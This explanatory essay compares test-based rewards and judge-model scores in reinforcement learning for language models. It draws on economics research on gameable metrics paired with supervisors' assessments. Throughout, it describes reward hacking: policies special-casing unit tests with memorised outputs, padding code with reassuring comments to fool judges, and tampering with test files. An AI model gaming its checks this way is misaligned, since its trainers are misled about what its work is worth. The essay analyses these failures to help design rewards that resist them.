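# Verifiable rewards and judge-model scores as imperfect objective and subjective measures

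## Two ways of scoring a model's answer during training

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a large language model. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and often after a round of imitating written demonstrations. The model answers many prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model is not shown a good answer, so the reward alone determines the direction in which it changes.

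A program can compute that reward by running unit tests on code or comparing a final answer with a reference. Alternatively, a second model can read the answer and grade it. Some developers use both methods on the same answer. The two scores measure different things and go wrong in different ways, so they sometimes disagree, but the training algorithm still needs a single number.

### From scores to a changed model

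Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and each answer sampled from it a rollout. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the policy produces rollouts, a scorer assigns rewards, a learning algorithm updates the policy's parameters, and the updated policy produces the next rollouts. A scoring mistake can therefore affect later rounds, because it changes the policy and so changes the answers the scorer receives next.

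In a small coding task, the prompt asks for a program that reads a list of whole numbers and prints the median, which is the middle value of the sorted list or, if the list has an even length, the average of the two middle values. The trainer has three tests. The program should print 2 for the list 3 1 2, 7 for the list 7 9 8 1 5, and 4 for the list containing only 4. A program that prints exactly the expected text on all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. Suppose the policy writes eight programs and two pass.

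A raw reward means little until the algorithm compares it with something. The methods that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) review in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* raise the probability of outputs that earn more than a baseline and lower the probability of outputs that earn less, where the baseline stands for what the policy would ordinarily get on that prompt. Proximal policy optimization, long the dominant method, estimates the baseline with an extra model that is typically as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The "advantage" of rollout i, the figure that decides how the rollout changes the policy, is then

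Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the reward of that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation run over all rollouts for the prompt. With two passes out of eight the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing program one of −0.58. The update pushes up the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two passing programs and pushes down every token in the other six, including the many tokens that had no bearing on the result. GRPO also caps the effect of any single update and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

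The method compares rollouts only with one another, so when all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group gives no signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update on a prompt is the contrast between its right and wrong answers, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. With k right answers out of G, that multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.5 when four of eight are right, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all or none are. Using the recorded solve rates of the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, meaning all right or all wrong. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as do Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging Offline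 and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Another variant, DAPO, discards the unanimous groups.

Under this arithmetic, the tests give training no direction if all eight median programs pass. If a judge model then grades the eight differently and its grades count toward the reward, those grades alone determine which programs become more likely. Adding the same bonus to all eight rewards would have no effect.

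### What a program can check

A verifiable reward is one that a program computes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on a model it trained to reason at length, describes the usual forms. For a mathematics problem, the policy has to put its final answer in a box so that a rule can find and check it. For a programming contest problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases fixed in advance. During training, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts per question, scored them this way, and added a reward for keeping to the required format.

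In economics, a verifiable reward is called an objective measure because a third party can repeat the check and get the same number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, lists the advantages: the checking program returns the same score every time, immediately and almost free of charge, and flattery does not affect it.

However, the tests check behaviour only on chosen inputs. All three lists in the median task have an odd number of entries, so a program that sorts the list and prints the middle element passes every test, although it gives a wrong answer for 1 2 3 4. This is a false accept, a wrong answer that the scorer credits. The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Another program always averages the two middle positions, which is correct for any list length because the positions coincide when the length is odd. But averaging produces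 a decimal, so the program prints 2.0 instead of the expected 2 and the text comparison fails. This is a false reject, a right answer that the scorer does not credit.

Both errors are common, and which is more common depends on the check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs which compare final answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Its stock example is a checker that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Unit tests err mostly by accepting wrong code. When untrained base models attempted MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger test suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the larger suite had also rejected some correct code.

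Whether an answer counts as wrong also depends on what the trainer wants. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is a false accept. An exact check may also cover only a small part of the task. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes building a model for corporate requests, notes that a response can satisfy formal checks on instructions without being complete, coherent or helpful.

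### What a judge can read

A judge is a model that reads an answer and scores it. One kind is a trained reward model, which learns from examples of better and worse answers to output a single number. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with preferences supplied by another language model. The other kind is a prompted language model, which receives written instructions with the answer, and perhaps a reference solution or the log of the test run. It may give one overall grade or go through a rubric. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the judge checks whether the response meets each criterion on a list, and a weighted total of these verdicts replaces unit tests. Judge scores are subjective because they rest on an assessor's judgement, and a different assessor may well score the same answer differently.

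A judge that reads the sort-and-take-the-middle program has a fair chance of noticing that it ignores lists of even length, even if the tests include no such lists. It can also give unmaintainable code a lower score. But unless someone supplies the test log, the judge has to infer the program's behaviour from its text, and it may accept a program that doesn't sort the list but includes a comment that it does.

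*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) collects the known weaknesses of judge-model scores. Reward models pick up irrelevant features such as length, and scores from those trained on comparisons are meaningful only within a single prompt. Prompted judges tend to be overconfident, and the order of the options can sway them. Judges are also limited by what developers show them. By design, the helpfulness model for DeepSeek-R1 assessed only the final summary, not the reasoning before it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), on a model for Indian languages, reports that the length of the hidden reasoning, which the judge never saw, drifted during training. When the developers rewarded the shortest reasoning, its mean length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

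Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison of the two kinds of scorer on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Other model-based scorers can err differently. On a different set with artificially corrupted answers, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

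These error rates are measured on a fixed collection of answers, but training keeps changing the answers, so it matters whether the policy can learn to cause an error. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which occur regardless of the answer's content, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as a format or a keyword. The policy can learn to produce that property, and GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts. Reward hacking means raising the reward through behaviour that does not serve the task the reward stands for. A program would hack the tests if it recognised the three test lists and printed 2, 7 and 4 from memory, and would hack the judge if it had no sorting step but a lot of reassuring commentary. Both are caused by distortion, a gap between what raises the measure and what raises the true value of the answer.

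DeepSeek considered judges more vulnerable to reward hacking than verifiable rewards in large-scale training, so it didn't use reward models for reasoning tasks. For general requests, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

### Two verdicts on one answer

DeepSeek's solution was to use programs to score tasks with checkable answers and judge models to score the rest. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a similar split, and Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics problems and chat requests in a single run, each with its own scorer. Under these arrangements, the same answer seldom or never receives both scores, so there is rarely a conflict between them to resolve.

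In one of its training set-ups, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) adds a quality bonus to the verifiable reward. A response gets the bonus only if its verifiable reward is positive and the judge's score exceeds a threshold, which is the judge's average score over the training data. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* corrected a verifiable reward with a reward model's score, and got its best results with a separate threshold for each prompt, set at the average score of eight answers from a much larger model. Developers choose the threshold, so a judge's "accept" is partly their decision. If reward-model scores are comparable only within a prompt, a single threshold for all prompts will be too lenient on some and too strict on others.

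Once such a line exists, two scorers can produce four combinations of verdicts. The table fills them with programs for the median task.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests accept** | Sorts the list, handles odd and even lengths, prints 2 | Sorts the list and prints the middle element, so fails on 1 2 3 4; or a correct program in a terse style that the judge marks down |
| **Tests reject** | Correct for every list but prints 2.0; or skips the sorting while its comments claim otherwise | Crashes on the first list |

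The tests and the judge can both accept a wrong program. For example, a program that averages the two middle values and drops the fraction prints 2 for the list 1 2 3 4, but the right answer is 2.5. It passes all three tests, and a judge could easily overlook the error.

The disagreements are harder to handle, because each of the two cells contains some answers that deserve reward and some that don't. If the trainer follows the judge when the tests accept an answer and the judge rejects it, the policy loses its reward for ignoring lists of even length, which is the purpose of having a judge, but it also loses its reward for correct programs in a style the judge scores low. If the trainer also follows the judge in the reverse case, the program that prints 2.0 is rightly rewarded, but the program that never sorts is wrongly rewarded too. The trainer cannot distinguish these answers using the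 two verdicts alone. To set the weight of each score, the trainer needs to know how often each kind of answer occurs and how that frequency changes as the policy learns.

Economists have studied the same pairing in workplaces where pay depends on both a metric that workers can game and a supervisor's subjective assessment. They found that the assessment can offset the metric's distortion. Does this hold when the worker is a model in training and the supervisor is another model, whose score the first can learn to game?

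## How a supervisor's assessment offsets a gameable metric

The retailer Sears paid its car-repair mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics talked customers into unnecessary work, California officials prepared to close the shops, and Sears dropped the scheme in 1992. At the food company Heinz, division managers earned a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, so they shifted shipment dates and paid early for services to produce a steady rise. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) argues from such cases that the harm came from paying on a number that employees could raise at the firm's expense, not from paying for performance itself.

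Many firms keep a gameable metric and add a supervisor's assessment. Baker and colleagues modeled this combination and showed how large the bonus for each measure should be and what limits the bonus based on the assessment.

### A bonus on the metric alone

A firm employs a worker over many periods. In each period the worker chooses a level of effort, a, between 0 and 1. The true value of the work, y, is 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise. Effort costs the worker γa², where γ sets how steeply the cost rises. More effort raises expected value at a rate of 1 and cost at a rate of 2γa, so the effort that maximizes their combined payoff, which economists call the first-best, is 1/(2γ).

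The firm would like to pay for y, the worker's contribution, but no court could enforce such a contract because y is too subtle for an outsider to verify. A court can verify only a metric, p, which is 1 with probability μa and 0 otherwise. The multiplier μ is how strongly effort affects the metric on a given day, relative to its effect on true value. When μ is near 1, effort raises both equally. When μ is near zero, effort barely raises the metric, and when μ is far above 1, a small effort raises the metric but does little for the firm. The worker sees μ before choosing how hard to work, but the firm does not. Because μ averages 1, the metric is right on average. The variance of μ (var μ) measures the metric's distortion and is zero for a perfect metric.

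Suppose the firm pays a bonus β whenever p is 1. Effort a earns the worker an expected bonus of μaβ at a cost of γa², so the worker chooses a = μβ/(2γ). Gaming in this model means working hardest on the days when the metric is easiest to move.

The firm also pays a base salary, set just high enough that the worker prefers the job to an outside wage w. Through that salary the firm ends up bearing the cost of all the worker's effort, including the misdirected part. Its expected profit per period is the expected value of the work, minus the cost of effort, minus the outside wage:

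profit = [2β − β²(1 + var μ)] / 4γ − w

The variance appears because cost depends on the square of effort, and the average of μ² is 1 + var μ. Profit is highest when

β* = 1 / (1 + var μ)

With a perfect metric, the best bonus is 1, which produces first-best effort. The best bonus falls to 0.5 at a variance of 1 and to 0.1 at a variance of 9.

This example shows why distortion calls for weak incentives. If γ is 3, first-best effort is 1/6. Suppose μ is 0.5 on half of all days and 1.5 on the other half, with a variance of 0.25. With a bonus of 1, the worker's effort is 1/12 on the low-μ days and 1/4 on the high-μ days. Average effort is still 1/6, so the firm gets as much value as it would under the first-best. But the average cost of effort is 0.104 instead of 0.083, because the added cost on high-effort days exceeds the saving on low-effort days. Cutting the bonus to 0.8 reduces cost by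 more than it reduces value, so value minus cost rises from 0.0625 to 0.0667, still below the first-best level of 0.0833.

### Adding a promise that no court enforces

The firm now promises a second bonus, b, whenever the supervisor sees at the end of a period that y is 1. In the basic version of the model, the supervisor sees y perfectly, so the assessment's only weakness is that the firm can deny that the work was good and keep the money. Economists call the bonus on the metric an explicit contract, because a court will enforce it, and the bonus on the assessment an implicit contract, because only trust supports it.

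If the firm could bind itself to pay, it would set b at 1, drop the metric and get first-best effort every day. The metric stays useful in this model only because the firm's promise to pay has limited credibility. That limit need not apply where code assigns the reward automatically.

Baker and colleagues derive the limit from the firm's reputation. A firm that breaks its promise saves b today, but its workers will never again accept a promised bonus. If r is the firm's discount rate, one dollar in every future period is worth 1/r dollars now. The firm keeps its word only if

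(profit per period with the promise − profit per period after breaking it) / r ≥ b

The discount rate can also stand for the chance that the relationship will end, since a firm that may soon close has less to lose by breaking its promise. With γ at 3 and an outside wage of 0.02, a firm that relies on the promise alone can credibly offer the full bonus of 1 at a discount rate of 5%. At 7% the most it can credibly offer is 0.89, and at 10% workers would not believe any promise.

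When the firm pays both bonuses, the worker's effort is (b + μβ)/(2γ). Part of it now responds to true value on every day, whatever μ happens to be. For any given b, the most profitable bonus on the metric is

β** = (1 − b) / (1 + var μ)

The promised bonus provides a share b of the ideal incentive. The metric's bonus is the remaining 1 − b, reduced for distortion by the same factor as when the metric is used alone. With a promised bonus of 0.6 and a variance of 1, the metric's bonus would be 0.2.

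Substituting this rule into the profit formula gives

profit = [1 − k(1 − b)²] / 4γ − w, where k = var μ / (1 + var μ)

The number k runs from 0 for a perfect metric towards 1 for a very distorted one, and the firm loses k(1 − b)²/4γ in profit compared with the first-best. This loss is proportional to (1 − b)², so promising a bonus of b = 0.5 based on the supervisor's assessment removes three quarters of it. Baker and colleagues report that their main results also hold when the supervisor makes mistakes, if those mistakes are independent of the metric's.

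### A better metric can weaken the promise or strengthen it

The largest bonus a firm can credibly promise depends on how well the firm would do after breaking that promise. Workers who no longer believe in promised bonuses may still accept a contract based on the metric.

If the firm can run profitably on the metric alone, it can break its promise and keep operating that way. The condition for keeping the promise then reduces to b ≤ 2 − 4γr/k. A better metric means a smaller k, which lowers the ceiling on b, and if k is below 2γr the firm cannot credibly promise anything. The two bonuses are therefore substitutes, and the firm relies more on the metric and less on the supervisor as the metric improves. Baker and colleagues stress that a nearly perfect metric rules out every promise, because cheating would cost the firm so little, even if the firm could have sustained a first-best promise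 without a metric.

The firm's profit can fall as a result. With γ at 3, an outside wage of 0.02 and a discount rate of 9%, the formulas give a profit of 0.051 per period when the variance is 3. If the variance falls to 1, the metric is far better, but no promise is credible any more and profit drops to 0.022. Profit doesn't return to 0.051 until the variance falls to about 0.17.

The relation reverses if the metric alone would lose money. A firm that breaks its promise then has to shut down and earns nothing, however much the metric improves within this range. A better metric still raises the profit from keeping the promise, so the firm can credibly offer a larger b. The metric's own bonus, β, could rise or fall, because lower distortion makes a larger β more useful but a larger b reduces the incentive that β needs to provide.

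If the firm would carry on after cheating, it has to match the outside wage whether or not it keeps its word, so the wage doesn't affect how much it can credibly promise. If the firm would close, a higher outside wage makes the relationship less valuable and reduces that amount.

"Substitutes" here describes how the best size of one bonus changes when the other measure improves. The mix can still earn more than one measure alone. In the same example, at a variance of 2, the two bonuses are substitutes, but the mix earns 0.042 per period, while the metric alone earns 0.008 and a promise alone is not credible.

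### Two contracts that work only together

The published version, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), uses "complements" for a stronger result, in which neither contract is profitable alone but a suitable combination is. The 1993 paper illustrates this with the same parameters: γ of 3, an outside wage of 0.02 and a discount rate of 9%.

A promise alone narrowly fails in this example. If the firm promised a bonus of 0.5, it would earn 0.0425 per period, but to be believed it would have to earn at least 9% of the bonus, or 0.045. No other bonus meets the 9% requirement either. The metric alone fails whenever its variance exceeds 19/6, or about 3.17, because even the best contract based on it then loses money.

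Now take a metric with a variance of 5. Used alone, even at its best weight, it loses the firm 0.006 per period. But if the firm adds a bonus of 0.083 on this metric to the promised 0.5, the poor metric adds a little incentive at low cost. Profit rises to 0.046, just enough to make the promise credible.

Other variances in the same formulas give the following results.

| var μ | Profit, metric alone | Credible promise, b | Metric's bonus beside it, β | Profit, both |
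|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.051 |
| 5 | −0.006 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.049 |
| 9 | −0.012 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.042 |
| 11 | −0.013 | none | none | no workable contract |

The promise grows over the first three rows, where the metric alone is profitable, and shrinks afterwards. The firm can still promise about 0.41 when the variance is just below 10.3, but above that point the metric adds too little to sustain any promise, so the firm closes.

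The range from 3.17 to 10.3 depends heavily on the discount rate. At 8.5% or below, the promise works without help. At 10%, the two contracts work only together between 3.17 and 4.5, and by about 12.7% that range has disappeared. The strong form of complementarity therefore occurs only when the firm is slightly too impatient to keep a promise unaided. The weaker form, in which a mix beats either measure alone, applies in far more cases.

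### Correcting the metric instead of grading the work

Baker and colleagues also analyse a second model, in which the supervisor learns μ instead of assessing y. This happens after the period ends and the metric has been measured. The supervisor then knows how easy the metric was to move in that period, so the firm can vary how much it pays for the same result.

The ideal payment for p = 1 would be 1/μ. The worker's effort is μ times the payment, divided by 2γ, so μ cancels and effort is first-best every day. In the earlier case with two kinds of day, the firm would pay 2 when μ was 0.5 and 2/3 when μ was 1.5, so a worker who hit the target on an easy day would earn a third as much as on a hard day.

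No outsider can verify μ, so this adjustment is also a promise, and the firm is most tempted to break it on days of low μ, when it owes the most. The firm does best to guarantee 2/3 for every success in the contract, the lowest amount ever due, and promise a further 4/3 on those days. With γ at 3, that promise is credible at discount rates up to 1.25%, compared with 0.83% if the firm left the whole payment to the supervisor's discretion.

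Both limits require a very patient firm. A less patient one should raise the guaranteed payment above 2/3 and accept too much effort when the metric is easy to move and too little when it is hard. A small increase in effort does almost no harm on easy days, when effort starts at the ideal level, and brings a larger gain on hard days, when it starts well below. The paper assumes that the supervisor judges μ perfectly after the fact, but acknowledges that real judgements are likely to be incomplete or imprecise.

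Under such a scheme, employees know exactly how the firm measures their work but have only an informal understanding of how much a given result will earn them. In the model, this vagueness makes sense because workers could use a fixed formula to work out which days to exploit.

### Lincoln Electric

The main real-world case in the 1993 paper is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. Its workers had no base salary. About half of their pay came from a piece rate on the quantity they produced, and the rest came from a year-end bonus that depended on a supervisor's rating of their dependability, quality, output, ideas and cooperation. Output therefore counted toward both the piece rate and the discretionary bonus, which Baker and colleagues read as an example of their second model.

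The year-end bonuses took half of the company's profit before tax and bonuses, so management had a strong short-term reason not to pay them. Baker and colleagues argue that the piece rate helped make the promise of bonuses believable, because it made the workforce so productive that the company had too much to lose by breaking its trust. Pay was about twice the average for manufacturing employees, and productivity was more than twice the industry average.

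But Lincoln's success alone cannot establish the mechanism. The company may have prospered for other reasons, and nobody observed how it would have done with only one of the two bonuses. Baker and colleagues claim only that the case is consistent with their models. They say the same of a law firm, a composite from a teaching case, that moved towards formal data as it grew too large for its partners to judge one another's work.

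### A trial in Pakistani schools

Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, randomly assigned pay schemes to 234 private schools in Pakistan in an 18-month trial. Every teacher in the control schools received a 5% raise. The other two groups shared a scale of raises from 0 to 10%, based on a teacher's rank within the school. One group ranked teachers by their manager's rating against criteria the manager had set in advance. The other ranked them by their students' test results, compared with those of students who had started at the same level. These two groups therefore differed only in how they ranked teachers.

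Compared with the flat raise, test scores rose by 0.086 standard deviations when pay was based on managers' ratings and by 0.092 when it was based on test scores, a difference well within the margin of error.

Teachers reached those scores in different ways. Observers scored 6,800 hours of classroom video and found that test-based pay increased test preparation from 0.14 to 0.76 minutes per 20-minute observation. It also led to harsher discipline, such as yelling, and lowered the rating of teaching quality by 0.07 points on a seven-point scale. Pay based on managers' ratings had no such effects, and teachers under that scheme came to work six more days than the control group, which came on 145.

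The evidence on what students lost under test-based pay is weaker. An index of socio-emotional development, covering traits such as love of learning and ethical behaviour, was 0.05 standard deviations higher under managers' ratings than under test-based pay. That difference is significant only at the 10% level, and neither scheme differed reliably from the flat raise. Test-based pay did most clearly worse on whether students liked their school or wanted to leave it.

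This pattern fits the idea that a supervisor can see and discourage effort that serves only the metric. But when Andrabi and Brown asked the managers to rate hypothetical teachers, they gave growth in test scores about twice as much weight as attendance or classroom management. The "subjective" scheme was therefore partly based on tests, with managers deciding how much the scores should count.

The scheme's effect also depended on who did the rating, with no detectable effect on test scores among the fifth of managers whom teachers considered least accurate. Andrabi and Brown found no sign of gender bias when they surveyed teachers and showed managers profiles with male or female names. But Brown (2026), in *Understanding Gender Discrimination by Managers*, looked at real evaluations in the same school chain and found that men and women received similar scores only when ratings served purely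 as feedback. When the ratings determined pay, women's raises were about 20% lower than those of equally productive men. Over half of that gap closed when managers were required to observe a teacher's lessons more often. The later result deserves more weight because it is based on decisions that affected teachers' pay.

Each school based its raises on ratings, on test results or on neither, so the trial compares the two measures but cannot show whether combining them would have worked better than either alone. The trial also did not test the model's central problem, that an employer can save money by marking everyone down, because the scale fixed in advance how many teachers would receive each raise.

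An earlier trial with tax collectors in Punjab, Pakistan, came closer to testing a mix. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken assigned 482 property tax units to one of three pay schemes or a control group. The first scheme paid for revenue alone, and the second adjusted pay for accurate assessments and taxpayer satisfaction. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, the third raised or cut pay based on the judgement of a committee of senior tax officials. Over two years, according to the research network J-PAL, revenue grew by 46% under the first scheme, 41% under the second and 36% under the third, compared with 28% in the control group.

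A scheme that also rewarded other things might be expected to raise revenue less, because revenue was itself the metric. But Khan and colleagues found little loss of taxpayer satisfaction when pay depended on revenue alone, which suggests that the metric was not badly distorted. Under the model, an assessor has little to correct when distortion is small.

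## When both measures are flawed, and what changes when the worker is a model

The strongest result in the workplace model, in which two contracts fail separately but succeed together, depends on the firm being tempted to break its promise. Training code applies a reward to every rollout, whether the reward comes from a test run or a judge, so the tests cannot help by making a promise more credible.

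In the model of Baker and colleagues, the supervisor sees true value perfectly, so a firm that could commit to paying for it would drop the metric. A trainer with a perfect judge could likewise drop the tests, which belong in the reward only because judges make mistakes. A simpler benefit can carry over to training, where two flawed measures may work better together than either does alone. How much better depends on how the flaws are related.

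### One set of tests, three judges

In this made-up example, a policy can put effort into real work on a program (a₁), into special-casing the tests (a₂), for instance by printing memorised outputs, and into polish (a₃), such as tidy layout and confident comments. Only real work has value, so the program is worth a₁. Effort costs (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)/2. Value minus cost is greatest when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = a₃ = 0, which gives a surplus of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

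The tests respond equally to real work and special-casing, so they measure a₁ + a₂. With a weight of t on the tests, the policy increases each kind of effort until more would bring no net gain, which gives a₁ = a₂ = t. The surplus is then t − t², which peaks at 1/4 when t = 1/2. This is half of the best possible surplus.

Now the trainer adds a judge's score with a weight of s. The result depends on what the judge responds to.

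| Judge's score | Best weights (t, s) | Real work | Wasted effort | Share of best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1/2, none | 1/2 | Special-casing 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ + a₃ (likes polish) | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3 | Special-casing 1/3, polish 1/3 | 2/3 |
| a₁ − a₂ (marks special-casing down) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | None | 1 |
| a₁ + a₂ (fooled by special-casing) | Any two that add up to 1/2 | 1/2 | Special-casing 1/2 | 1/2 |

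Used alone, the judge model that favors polish would reach half of the best surplus, the same as the tests. Combining the two helps because real work raises both scores, while special-casing raises only the test score and polish raises only the judge's score.

The judge that marks special-casing down exactly cancels the tests' flaw. Used alone, it would reward the policy for pushing a₂ below zero by distorting the program to look unlike special-casing, for example by avoiding constants that the task requires. The tests discourage this, so the mix beats the judge alone. If a₂ cannot fall below zero, the judge achieves the full surplus without the tests.

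If special-casing earns a high score from the judge model as easily as it passes the tests, adding that score amounts to counting the tests twice.

Economists often use "complements" in a stricter sense, in which raising one weight increases the benefit of raising the other. The tests and the judge that rewards polish are not complements in this sense, even though combining them helps. The marginal benefit of weight on the tests is 1 − 2t − s, which shrinks as the judge's weight, s, grows because the judge already provides part of the incentive for real work. With the judge that scores a₁ − a₂, changing one weight doesn't affect the benefit of raising the other. The two measures are strict complements only if the judge penalizes special-casing more than it rewards real work, as with a₁ − 2a₂.

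### When both measures make the same mistakes

Baker and colleagues represent an imperfect supervisor by giving the assessment its own multiplier, ε, which works like the metric's μ. As the variance of ε rises, the best contract relies less on the assessment and more on the metric. They assume the two multipliers are independent, so the supervisor is no more likely to be easy to impress on days when the metric is easy to move.

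When the worker is a policy, each prompt corresponds to a day. Independence fails if the prompts with weak tests are also the ones on which the judge is easy to fool. This could happen with an obscure edge case that the test writer forgot and the judge overlooks, as in the median program that drops the fraction. Showing the judge the test log could have the same effect if the judge treats a pass as proof of correctness.

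Without the promise, simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose both multipliers have a mean of 1, a variance of 1 and a covariance of c. With a weight of β on the tests and b on the judge, effort is (βμ + bε)/(2γ), and the expected surplus is

[2(β + b) − 2β² − 2b² − 2(1 + c)βb] / 4γ

The best possible surplus is 1/4γ. The two measures are equally good, so the best weights are equal, at 1/(3 + c) each, and the mix reaches

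2 / (3 + c)

of the best surplus, compared with 1/2 for one measure alone. Independent errors give 2/3. The share drops to 0.57 at a covariance of 0.5 and to 0.53 at 0.8, and at 1 the benefit of mixing is gone. Errors that tend to offset each other help more, with a share of 0.8 at a covariance of −0.5.

For the three judges in the made-up example, this formula gives 0 for the one that rewards polish, 1 for the one that rewards special-casing, and −1 for the one that penalizes special-casing. In the version with multipliers, c can approach −1 but not reach it, because μ and ε are always positive. The last term in the surplus is therefore always negative, so putting more weight on one measure reduces the benefit of adding weight to the other.

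Shared errors do more damage when the judge is the worse measure. The best weight on the tests is proportional to the judge's variance minus c, the covariance of their errors, and the best weight on the judge is proportional to the tests' variance minus c. Suppose the tests have a variance of 1 and the judge a variance of 3. If their errors are independent, the weights are 3/7 and 1/7, and the mix reaches 57% of the best surplus. If the covariance is 1, a correlation of about 0.58, the judge's best weight is zero. A trainer choosing a judge therefore needs to know how it performs on the answers that the tests get wrong, which its overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

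### Measures that cover each other's gaps

Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, analyses this problem for any number of actions and measures. The balanced scorecard is a management method that rates a business on financial results and on other things, such as customer satisfaction. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if no behaviour can change one measure while leaving the true value and all the other measures unchanged. Tests combined with the judge that rewards polish are not balanced, because special-casing raises the test result without changing the true value or the judge's score.

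Budde proves that if a set of measures is balanced and none is redundant, a weighted sum of them can produce ideal effort, with a nonzero weight on every measure. Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who devised the scorecard, had worried that a weighted sum would pay managers well for excelling at a few goals while neglecting the rest. They wanted managers to reach a minimum on every critical measure before getting any bonus. Budde finds no theoretical support for their worry as long as the measures are balanced and the weights are right.

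Those conditions are hard to meet when a policy can game its tests in many ways. A weighted sum of the tests and one judge removes all gaming only if the judge penalises each trick in proportion to its gain on the tests. If the judge penalises memorised outputs heavily but does not penalise code that tampers with the test files, no single weight can correct for both.

Budde also examines what the subjective part of pay should assess. In one example, two tasks are equally valuable, but the verifiable measure counts the first task double. If pay depends only on that measure, the worker puts 1.2 units of effort into the first task and 0.6 into the second, instead of the ideal 1 unit each, and the surplus is 90% of the maximum. The firm can keep this contract and add a bonus for reaching the ideal by doing more of the second task and slightly less of the first. That bonus needs to be only 0.1,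 compared with 1 if the whole reward depended on the firm's judgement.

Budde favors a small bonus because the firm is less tempted to withhold it. A trainer doesn't have that problem and could get the same effort from an ordinary weighted sum. There may still be a reason to ask the judge only about what the tests miss, since a judge that regrades correctness could repeat the tests' mistakes or add its own. But Budde assumes that the firm knows how every action affects every measure and can see the worker's contribution precisely, and few trainers know that much about a judge.

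The best weighted sum can also give one measure a negative weight. Suppose special-casing raises the judge's score half as much as it raises the test score, so that the judge measures a₁ + a₂/2. The sum reaches the full surplus with a weight of 2 on the judge and −1 on the tests, which, oddly, takes reward away for passing tests. This follows from a result of Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994), who showed that a firm can use two verifiable measures with different biases to produce any division of effort between two tasks. If both measures favour the same task, the more biased one gets a negative weight.

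The arithmetic assumes that lowering a measure takes as much effort as raising it. That assumption fits code poorly, because one typing error can fail every test. If the trainer rules out negative weights, the best choice here is to use the judge alone, which reaches 80% of the best surplus.

### Paying only when both measures approve

A different model supports Kaplan and Norton's preference for minimum standards. In *Biased Supervision*, Delfgaauw and Souverijn (2014) consider a shop where headquarters sees only sales and the manager cares too much about service. The salesperson neglects service if the bonus depends on sales, and neglects sales if it depends on the manager's rating. When the two measures are equally biased and equally reliable, the two kinds of bonus are equally costly to the firm.

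The best contract in the paper's model pays the bonus only if the salesperson meets a sales target and also gets a good rating. The target prevents the manager from demanding service at the expense of sales, and the rating prevents the salesperson from chasing sales alone. Suppose the metric gives sales four times as much weight as service, and the manager does the reverse. The manager can see the salesperson's effort 80% of the time, and the salesperson cannot falsify the sales figure 80% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the firm's payoff is then 0.59 with either measure alone and 0.96 with both, where 1 is the ideal.

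If the manager and the metric favour the same task, this works only when the manager's bias is weaker. Otherwise the contract cannot balance effort better than the metric would alone. The manager and the metric also must not differ too much in reliability. If the manager seldom sees what the salesperson does, the salesperson reaches the target in whatever way takes the least effort. If the sales figure is easy to falsify, the manager ignores the target.

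Delfgaauw and Souverijn also show that a negative weight on the manager's rating would fail, because the manager could threaten a disobedient salesperson with a good rating. That objection does not apply in training, because a judge with fixed parameters cannot threaten the model. The limit on shared bias still matters, because requiring a pass from both the judge and the tests would not remove special-casing if it gets past the judge at least as easily as it gets past the tests.

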